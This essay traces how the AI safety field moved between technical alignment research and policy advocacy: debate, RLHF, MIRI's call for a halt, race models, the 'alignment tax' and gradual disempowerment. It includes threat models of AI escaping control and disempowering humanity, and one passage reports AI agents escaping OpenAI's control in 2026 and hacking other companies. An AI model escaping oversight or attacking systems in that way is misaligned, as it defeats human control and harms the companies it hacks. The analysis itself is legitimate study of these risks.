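In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. The paper is about debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. The method works only if honest arguments tend to beat dishonest ones despite the judge's biases. Language models of the time could not argue well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed replacing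 both AIs with people. The experiments would need someone who knew how to recruit participants, train judges and measure their mistakes, but they would not need machine learning.

This was a real opportunity for psychologists, but they would be helping to answer a question the alignment researchers had chosen. Nobody was asking them whether companies should build such systems or who should control them.

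Later appeals were similar. In 2021 Andy Jones of Anthropic argued in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that safety teams needed good programmers even if they knew little about machine learning. In 2022 an employee of Ought, the non-profit behind the research assistant Elicit, extended the argument to product managers and designers, who could decide, for instance, how much of an AI's reasoning to show to users. Users might prefer a short answer but need the details to judge whether to trust it. One reader objected that these people were useful only if somebody already had a safety method worth building on a large scale.

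Another appeal from that period was addressed to almost everyone else. It listed people who could run retreats, design websites, do researchers' taxes, sort out their visas or clean their offices. It argued that brilliant computer scientists would struggle to do their work without such help.

Around the end of 2022, one community-builder observed that most recruiters in the field were looking for the best mathematicians and programmers, and suggested giving outsiders questions suited to their own disciplines. Economists could study how to make companies pay for the harm their systems cause, and political scientists could work out which regulations might win support. But the community-builder also warned that established academics might resist new ideas, and that a larger community would be harder to lead and might disagree more, and recommended screening people before inviting them in.

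### How Ahmed and colleagues explain the field's growth

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the very long-term future had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. To learn how such a community forms and keeps going, they studied four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions.

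Their main finding is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They describe an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. People like this carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Donors sped this up. In 2022 the Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, made many grants to the community before his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

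Ahmed and colleagues convincingly explain how a shared picture of AI risk could spread without anyone imposing it, but they do not show that the picture is wrong. Most academic subjects also pass on their assumptions through journals, prizes and mentors. Because they deliberately left other groups, such as AI ethics researchers, out of their detailed analysis, it is hard to say whether the AI safety community is unusually closed. They also found that the community turned its moral beliefs into policy recommendations as well as technical work, so their study explains the growth of the whole community better than the dominance of engineers within it.

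The study appeared in a special issue intended as a critique. Its editors believed that a few wealthy industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed has since interviewed people and presented early findings at UC Santa Cruz (2025). Interviews may give better evidence of why individuals chose technical careers.

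### Did alignment researchers speed up AI?

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, argues that the technical safety work that standard career advice recommended did a great deal to make AI more powerful. He says that the original plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems are able to do), but that leading alignment researchers did the reverse.

Much of his case concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use those predictions as the reward for training the first model further. Christiano, Irving, Amodei and others developed the method partly as a first step towards supervising stronger systems. It also made language models much better products. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of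 a model more than a hundred times larger trained only to copy good examples.

Ngo traces a similar pattern at three companies:

- At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to build much larger language models, arguing in part that safety researchers needed them. Colleagues defended WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, as a way to make AI more honest. It became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.
- DeepMind had paid little attention to language models until Irving arrived from OpenAI. He helped to start its first large one in 2020, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.
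- Anthropic's first paper presented the building of a general-purpose AI assistant as a way to study alignment.

Some of these researchers also warned of an "overhang": if developers held back while chips kept improving, somebody could later combine the new chips with neglected ideas and make a sudden, dangerous leap. They argued that progress now would therefore slow progress later. Ngo replies that people used this argument to justify speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on, and assumed that some other part would remain slow.

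His complaint is about trust. He thinks that people who achieve the opposite of their stated aim should explain what happened, and that the alignment community rarely asked them to because it was afraid to criticise powerful members. He does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world.

The most detailed reply came from Sam Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that people cannot easily check. He accepted many of Ngo's examples and agreed that the overhang arguments looked weak in retrospect. But he thought nearly any progress on alignment would make AI more useful, because a model that ignores its user's wishes is a poor product, so commercial benefits alone do not show that the research was a mistake. He also thought things could have been much worse. Today's models could cause far more damage than they do, and they write out much of their reasoning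 in a form people can read. Marks partly credited the alignment researchers' choices for this, while Ngo thought much of it was luck.

Others in the discussion defended a more careful version of the overhang argument. They argued that the pace of AI progress matters most once AI is nearly dangerous, because governments and researchers will do most of their useful work then. If developers reach that stage early, they will have fewer chips, so they may pass through it more slowly. This argument holds only if chips are what limits progress. Ngo pointed out that many of the same people now expect AI to improve its own software very quickly without new chips, in which case the earlier haste did little good.

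Another participant said that Ngo could not call the decisions irrational without estimating their benefits as well as their downsides, because the people who made them had never denied the downsides. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that this uncertainty had let people believe whatever suited their careers. He conceded that OpenAI's early RLHF work might have been a reasonable bet at the time, after being told that Yudkowsky had praised one of the papers. He also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to delay an influential paper on how models improve with size, after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had held it back for about six months.

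The history is better supported than the verdict. A researcher who was at OpenAI at the time remembers telling colleagues that the honesty argument for WebGPT was bad, which supports Ngo's account. But rival companies and academics were also working on neural networks, and Ngo himself rejects the idea that only OpenAI could have produced large language models. It is unknown how many years, if any, alignment researchers saved them.

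His argument weakens the assumption that technical safety work is always the cautious choice. But he thinks most governance work is even more likely to backfire, so his argument doesn't support moving to policy. He prefers research aimed at a deep scientific understanding of intelligence, done by people willing to criticise their employers.

### Why the technical framing won

The need for scientific respectability explains much of the focus on technical research, particularly before 2018. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *Concrete Problems* answered that kind of ridicule by leaving out superintelligence, and Open Philanthropy openly considered what AI researchers would respect. But Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the community also built its own intellectual world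 outside universities, escaping some of academia's faults and perhaps losing some of its strengths.

The founders' backgrounds are a weaker explanation. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Amodei naturally turned to mathematics or machine learning, but Bostrom was a philosopher and Dafoe a political scientist. The main funder also supported policy work, as the Georgetown grant shows. Its choices had more influence on which technical research flourished than on the preference for technical work.

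Developers had a stronger effect, because they had the money to employ people and technical safety work was useful to them. It improved their products and was reassuring. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, replying to Ngo, recalled that around 2018 the company advised researchers who were asked about existential risk to dismiss the fear as science fiction and say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, because experts were building it. Middle managers resisted franker answers more than the company's leaders did, and it took months of internal argument to change the advice. A company can easily accept that its product needs better engineering, but it has much less reason to pay people to ask whether it should build the product at all.

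Yudkowsky's distrust of politics had some influence, but by 2020 many people who took governance seriously had a more practical doubt. Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI and was making AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that it was hard to identify intermediate goals that would clearly improve the outcome. A badly designed law might be worse than none and hard to repeal, whereas a researcher whose experiment failed could usually try another.

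There was also a good case for the technical framing. Nobody knew how to align a system much more capable than its supervisors, and very few people were trying to find out. Governments that wanted to require safe AI would have had no reliable method to mandate. These were strong reasons to train more researchers, regardless of what funders and employers preferred.

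## Why did parts of the field turn to policy and public argument after 2022?

In 2022 and 2023, some of the people who had argued longest for technical research came to think that researchers would not solve alignment in time, and that governments and the public might listen after all. Losing hope in alignment did not by itself send anyone into policy. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

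### Katja Grace's case for slowing AI

That December, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that the field had dismissed an obvious option without examining it. Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. She complained that people who feared AI applied a double standard. They had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, and they met each difficulty with more effort. But when someone suggested stopping dangerous AI instead, they objected that this would mean coordinating too many other people. Grace tentatively guessed that slowing AI was worth trying, and she wanted people to approach it with the ambition they brought to alignment.

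She first argued that people can hold back a valuable technology. By her account, US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised their own moratorium, and many countries avoid human cloning without any explicit agreement. The comparison is weaker for a technology that governments expect to give them a military advantage. Her closest examples of that kind are nuclear and biological weapons, which she acknowledged may not be very useful.

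The most common objection was that if careful people slow down, reckless ones will win. Grace answered with three simple games. Two players each own goods worth 10, and each can spend 1 on building. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Grace then supposed that if anyone builds, both players may lose everything, either for certain or with a 50% chance. One player's average results are as follows:

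| | Both build | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| Certain destruction | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% chance of destruction | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

In the arms race, building pays whatever the rival does. If destruction is certain, building never pays, even if the rival builds. With a 50% chance of destruction, the best move is to copy the rival. With these payoffs, building always pays if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never pays if it is above 90%. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and a heavier penalty for human extinction would lower the 45% threshold. The games show that a race is not inevitable, but real rivals may disagree about the odds, and one who thinks the danger is tiny will keep building.

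She also made a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half of one player's safety work also protects the other. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts everything into speed. The other player's best choice is still to put everything into safety and lose the race, because this makes the winner's AI safer. This supports technical research at least as much as it supports slowing down. It also depends on the winner using the loser's safety work, which Yudkowsky had never thought likely.

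Steven Byrnes, who later defended MIRI's old plan, had warned that a campaign for regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies. Grace replied that many of those researchers were worried too, since the median respondent in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. Others told her that ordinary people would never understand the argument. She answered that she had discussed it easily with drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist. This is thin evidence, though events soon supported her.

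Grace was not troubled by regulators' ignorance, because ignorant regulators often slow things down by accident. This is a fair reply to doubts that regulation can slow AI, but it doesn't address Luke Muehlhauser's worry that a bad law may do harm and be hard to repeal. She told people who thought a delay of a year or two would be worthless that research would continue in the meantime, and that public opinion can change within weeks, as it did in February 2020 when COVID-19 was spreading. She left open whether faster progress now might be safer, as the overhang argument implies.

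### What changed in 2023

Slowing AI became a much more common goal around the time Grace published. Her influence is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter about an "out-of-control race" between developers. Its signatories asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* The leading developers did not pause. Yudkowsky thought the request far too modest. In *TIME* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. His article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week.

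In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) describes as the three most cited living AI scientists. Holden Karnofsky had once doubted MIRI because it lacked this kind of endorsement. But the statement committed its signatories to nothing, so company heads could sign it and keep building AI. Although the signatures were good evidence that experts took the danger seriously, they were only weak evidence that anyone would accept a halt.

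Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum on AI in December 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe. In his *Written statement* to the senators, Bourgon (2023) still described MIRI as an organisation that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

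### MIRI's new priorities

In MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought the field was very unlikely to make progress on alignment quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Its own research programme had largely failed by 2020, and it thought most other researchers were avoiding the central difficulty. OpenAI's latest models had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which suggested that dangerous AI might need few further discoveries. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI.

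Policymakers and the public had responded better than MIRI expected. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of careless or malicious hands. Failing that, it hoped they would at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

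MIRI was not confident that policy work would succeed. Bourgon wrote that "policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked worse. This case for policy depends on alignment research having even worse odds, so someone more hopeful about alignment can accept everything MIRI said about politics and still prefer research.

Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that a technical group could switch to persuading the majority if AI developed slowly. MIRI had now made that switch, but Yudkowsky had also thought that such persuasion takes decades, and MIRI's researchers expected to have about one decade. Bourgon answered that early work might still help later, for example if an AI disaster short of extinction alarmed the public.

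He added that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had led MIRI's research, thought people should not attempt alignment with their present intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the smarter people this produced. Wei Dai had long preferred a similar plan. A halt for that purpose would have to last much longer than one meant to give today's researchers a few extra years. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI spoke of stopping "for a very long time".

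### Objections to the change

MIRI's announcement included a dissent from one staff member, Lisa Thiergart. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI was better at research. She wanted more technical work that would help governments write safety standards. She also expected more from persuading AI companies and scientific advisers than from new regulation in the next one to three years.

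Many people outside MIRI welcomed the announcement, which worried one reader. The reader argued that these supporters probably had no political power, but that some of them might have helped solve the technical problem. In the reader's view, MIRI would therefore gain little influence and mainly discourage research. The doubt about influence was reasonable, since MIRI had spent most of its history talking to technical audiences. The fear about research was less convincing, because by 2024 most technical safety researchers worked at companies and universities that had never followed MIRI's approach.

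Another reader thought MIRI had given up on the science too early. By this reader's estimate, only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and then Einstein's work changed the field quickly. Lack of progress by a few like-minded people is poor evidence that a problem is insoluble. But MIRI's argument was about time, and that lack of progress is also no reason to expect a breakthrough within a particular decade.

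Telling the public that alignment was extremely hard could also damage MIRI's reputation. If researchers then seemed to make progress, people might stop believing MIRI's other warnings, even if the progress was an illusion. One MIRI staff member accepted this risk because the claim was honest and central to the argument. Without that claim, they would be much less keen on government intervention.

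### What seventeen experts thought the field had got wrong

FAR.AI, the research institute, interviewed experts while these opinions were changing. Euan McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, describes 17 conversations held between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. He chose people partly for their varied opinions and backgrounds and partly because he could reach them. Their criticisms included these:

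- Nine thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's.
- Eight called it too insular. Some of them wanted more contact with universities, social scientists or AI ethics researchers.
- Six thought it communicated badly, and four of these found some of its public voices too extreme or strange.
- Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic existed, since worries about safety had helped to create all three.
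- Four said that too many people adopted the views of a few leaders.
- Three said the field had underestimated governance and public outreach.
- Three thought that campaigning for a pause was itself a mistake, while one supported a pause.

Jamie Bernardi attributed the neglect of policy to a general mistrust of governments and little faith in people's ability to coordinate. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, suspected people of motivated reasoning, wanting the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Both explanations fit some of the field's history, though technical work can be useful even if people chose it because they enjoyed it.

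These numbers are minimums, because McLean did not raise every subject with everyone. He invited several people from MIRI, but none was available, so the sample leaves out the best-known converts to policy. Policy had become a respectable answer to AI risk by then, but it had not displaced research. When asked what might prevent a catastrophe, the experts talked about sensible regulation, but also about technical solutions, a more careful culture among AI researchers and a basic science of AI.

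### MIRI's campaign for a halt

In May 2024 MIRI said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares took this argument to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which became a bestseller. They predict, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's article *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that some readers might be put off but someone had to say what was happening.

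MIRI still employs researchers, but many now study how a halt could work. One of them, according to MIRI's *Aaron Scher* page, is a psychology graduate who managed alignment research teams before joining its Technical Governance Team in July 2024. He looks for ways to verify that countries are complying with an AI agreement. In late 2025 the team compared four ways governments might respond to AI that was about to surpass people, and concluded that only a global halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. That conclusion is unsurprising, because MIRI had already chosen that policy. The team's sample treaty is more useful to sceptics because it gives them specific terms to criticise.

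MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that readers interested in those subjects will also read the argument about extinction. An early reader of Grace's essay pointed out a drawback of this approach. Complaints about lost jobs, copyright or disinformation win support for slowing AI, but they would apply equally to many technologies that don't threaten anyone's survival, and allies can start to adopt one another's beliefs. In November 2026 MIRI also launched an advertising campaign with the creative agency Don't Panic. *rcc's Shortform* (2026) objected that the campaign's video appealed to viewers' feelings about extinction without defining superintelligence or explaining why it would kill anyone.

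MIRI's demand for an indefinite global halt has not changed since 2024, but others have moved towards it. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* how AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control that summer and hacked other companies. In September Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). By the autumn, AI company heads and more than a thousand employees had called for a potential slowdown, though most of them were not asking for an indefinite global halt.

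Some advocates now think an international treaty would take too long. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests that superintelligence could arrive by early 2028. He therefore urges non-technical people to work on whatever could slow AI within 6 to 12 months, by pressing AI companies or lobbying California's government. He would turn to the federal government only after an incident about ten times as severe as the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He still wants some people to work on alignment in case nobody stops superintelligence.

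### The case for putting technical research first

*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead. Keeping a responsible developer in the lead achieves little unless that developer knows how to make its systems safe.

A halt doesn't remove the need for that knowledge either, because unless it lasts forever, somebody will eventually have to build advanced AI safely. Two of McLean's experts gave further reasons to continue. Evan Hubinger said that more capable models had made experiments much more informative than a few years earlier. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse by confining it to weaker models, and might push AI development to places with looser rules.

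The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) has built its whole programme around technical foundations. Its founders come from cryptography and other fields where researchers turned vague ideas into exact definitions and then designed mechanisms to satisfy them. They want to do the same for AI by defining a safety property in advance, building a system that guarantees it under stated assumptions, and checking whether the guarantee still holds when the system is combined with tools, people and institutions. They value testing for finding failures but argue, much as Yudkowsky did in 2013, that it cannot show that important kinds of failure are absent.

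Wei Dai's warning about false assumptions in security proofs applies to these guarantees too. RESI's founders share MIRI's urgency because they think there is only limited time to influence how people build superintelligence, but they don't share its conclusion that research will come too late. They also accept that technical success will require influence over policy, regulation and enforcement.

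## Would solving alignment be enough to prevent a catastrophe?

Even a perfect alignment method would not protect anyone from a developer who ignored it. The central argument for non-technical work starts from this point. It is a chain of three conditions, and all of them have to hold:

- Somebody finds a method of aligning very capable AI before anyone builds it.
- Every developer that can build such a system uses the method.
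- No catastrophe arrives by another route, such as misuse, a seizure of power, war or a gradual loss of human influence.

The overall chance of safety is the chance of finding an alignment method, times the chance that every developer adopts it once it exists, times the chance of then escaping the other dangers. If these were, for illustration, 50%, 35% and 80%, the overall chance would be 14%. Guaranteeing a method would double it to 28%, and guaranteeing adoption instead would raise it to 40%. But if the chance of finding a method were 1%, work on adoption and the other dangers could not raise the total above 1%.

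The chain leaves out one way of staying safe, which is the halt that MIRI wants, with nobody building the dangerous systems at all.

### Ten developers and one method

Suppose an alignment method exists and ten developers could each build a dangerous system. Each has a 90% chance of adopting the method, independently of the others. The chance that all ten adopt it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so even a group of ten fairly responsible developers would usually include at least one who did not use it. For a 90% chance that all ten adopt it, each would need about a 99% chance of doing so.

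Real developers' decisions are not independent. They read the same papers, hire from the same universities and may have to obey the same laws. In every row of this table, each developer still adopts the method with probability 0.9:

| How the decisions are related | Chance that all ten adopt |
|---|---|
| Independent | 35% |
| Half the time they all follow one shared decision, otherwise independent | 62% |
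| They always follow one shared decision | 90% |
| Exactly one of the ten always refuses | 0% |

Laws, common standards, or a method that works well enough for everyone to want it can make developers decide together. The last row describes a market in which restraint by nine companies makes defecting more profitable for the tenth. Something similar happened in early 2026, when the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after the company refused its demands on safety grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement left broad room for military use.

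The result also changes if one company is so far ahead that nobody else could build a dangerous system. Only its decision would count, and the chance would be 90%. But it would have to stay ahead or stop others from catching up, and a company with that much power could itself cause a disaster.

These figures all assume that one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, as did Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for local strategies. If aligned systems could instead contain the damage from one misaligned rival, nine adopters out of ten would be enough. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe would then rise from 35% to 74%, assuming developers decide independently. If aligned systems could contain two such rivals, it would rise to 93%. How much universal adoption matters therefore depends on how well people with powerful AI can defend themselves against someone else's.

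### The alignment tax

A developer's willingness to adopt an alignment method depends partly on the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance it accepts to make a system safe. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That same month Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies worry about safety, but they reached different conclusions about how much delay to accept.

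The alignment tax can be negative, as it was for RLHF, which developers adopted without being persuaded. But competition does not reward every kind of safety. Drivers will pay for a car that protects them in a crash, whereas the damage from a misaligned AI could fall on everybody. Its developer would pay the whole cost of preventing that damage but suffer only a small part of it.

It also matters whether developers face the tax once or repeatedly. In an online debate about human control of AI, one participant imagined a careful company racing a careless one. The careful company is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and it spends an extra month on safety. It now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, so its chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the safety work has a 50% chance of success, the chance that the careful company wins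 with an aligned system is 1/6. The delay is a serious disadvantage, but the participant expected the company to face it only once, because aligned systems could then help align their successors. An opponent expected the tax to return with every generation. Developers have to check even a system that is aligned, and companies that skip expensive checks will move faster.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) with Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The paper presents a mathematical model of how much safety developers give up in a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anything between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins,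 so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams do not care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the expected gain is *se*ε/µ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous if it does, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams have no reason to change course once the gain equals the loss, which happens at

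*s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). More teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*) makes a disaster more likely. A larger µ makes it less likely, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered what happens when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If everybody's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and a leader with a close rival takes more risks. Setting µ to 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

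| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a result that surprised the three researchers. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but not always. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

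The researchers recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. They thought people could do little to change µ because it depends mainly on the technology. But good alignment research might have the same effect as raising µ. If a new method halves the alignment tax, the speed a team loses by being completely safe, that is mathematically equivalent to doubling µ. When no team knows anyone's capability, halving the alignment tax, the enmity or the number of teams reduces the danger by the same amount. The model therefore gives no general reason to prefer diplomatic work to technical work, and the choice depends on which of these changes is easiest to make.

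The model is less useful on the hardest part of the problem, because it assumes that any team can be completely safe if it accepts being slower. It also assumes that there is a single winner and that teams know how much risk they are taking. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the last assumption doesn't hold in the real race, because people who favour racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the gains from winning and neglect the alternatives. Better information about the dangers could therefore slow a race, even if better information about rivals speeds it up.

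### What an aligned AI could still be used for

Suppose every developer has adopted an alignment method that works. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, lists four sources of catastrophe: failure to control powerful AI, misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in (a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove). Alignment directly addresses the first, but it could make the other three worse.

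An AI system that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a terrorist than one that doesn't. Developers can train it to refuse terrorists, but that doesn't help if the developer or its government is the danger. In Todd's example, the company's AI workforce outnumbers all human workers and does what the company wants. Solving alignment might even make war more likely, if one country expected its rival to gain an obedient and overwhelmingly powerful AI and decided to attack first.

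### Many people and many systems

Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, argued in 2020 that even the technical problem had been defined too narrowly. Their paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classifies cases by the number of people and AI systems involved. They found that technical research on catastrophic risk had mostly studied one person, or one united organisation, giving instructions to one AI system.

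They did not expect this simple arrangement to last once someone had built a powerful system. Outsiders would want a share of control. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, and they could sell copies. Rivals would try to build their own. The world would soon contain many systems acting for many people with conflicting aims.

In one scenario from Critch and Krueger, a group runs a powerful AI system that lacks a crucial ability. Another group publishes an algorithm, and the first group's system finds it and gains that ability. The combination is now unstoppable, but neither group designed it or tried to align it. In another scenario, automated companies gradually replace those run by people, first in finance and manufacturing, then in mining and forestry. Once these companies can trade with each other and no longer need people, their pollution or use of resources could make the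 Earth uninhabitable.

Critch and Krueger give historical evidence both for and against the idea that people would manage to coordinate once they had powerful AI that obeyed them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. But competing automated trading systems helped to cause the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, and the generals of the First World War failed to adapt their tactics to the machine gun. Critch and Krueger do not predict whether people would coordinate over AI, but they want people to prepare for the possibility that they won't.

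Most of this preparation would be technical. *ARCHES* describes 29 directions for AI research, including systems that several parties with different aims can oversee together. It suggests social science for a separate problem, the risk that alarmism or party politics might prevent people from discussing the danger sensibly. The paper is therefore good evidence that the field framed the problem too narrowly, but much weaker evidence that it needed fewer engineers.

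### Gradual disempowerment

Krueger later co-wrote a more radical argument with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. A company needs workers and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence even where their votes count for little. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Managers who insist on making decisions themselves lose to competitors who let AI decide. Each loss of influence makes the others harder to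 resist, because companies that have replaced their staff can use their growing wealth to change laws and public opinion. In the end, people might be unable to secure the resources they need to live.

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts almost all of this in his newsletter essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, humanity has to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, it has to keep control of AI systems that are better than people at nearly everything, while competition rewards whoever hands the most control to those systems. He doubts that the paper's proposed remedies, such as taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight, would survive this competition. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

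Tom Davidson, another AI risk researcher, gave one of the most detailed replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of the story depend on either misaligned AI or a few people gaining too much power. Without either, people who lost their jobs could still vote, own shares and have honest AI advisers invest for them. Presidents and company heads would want to keep their power, and their advisers would warn them if they were about to lose it.

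A defender of the paper answered that formal power can outlast real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the King's name, but the King no longer decides how the government spends them. Another participant objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and Parliament drove out James II. This is a good objection to the claim that people would not notice they were losing power, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, since the kings noticed and still lost.

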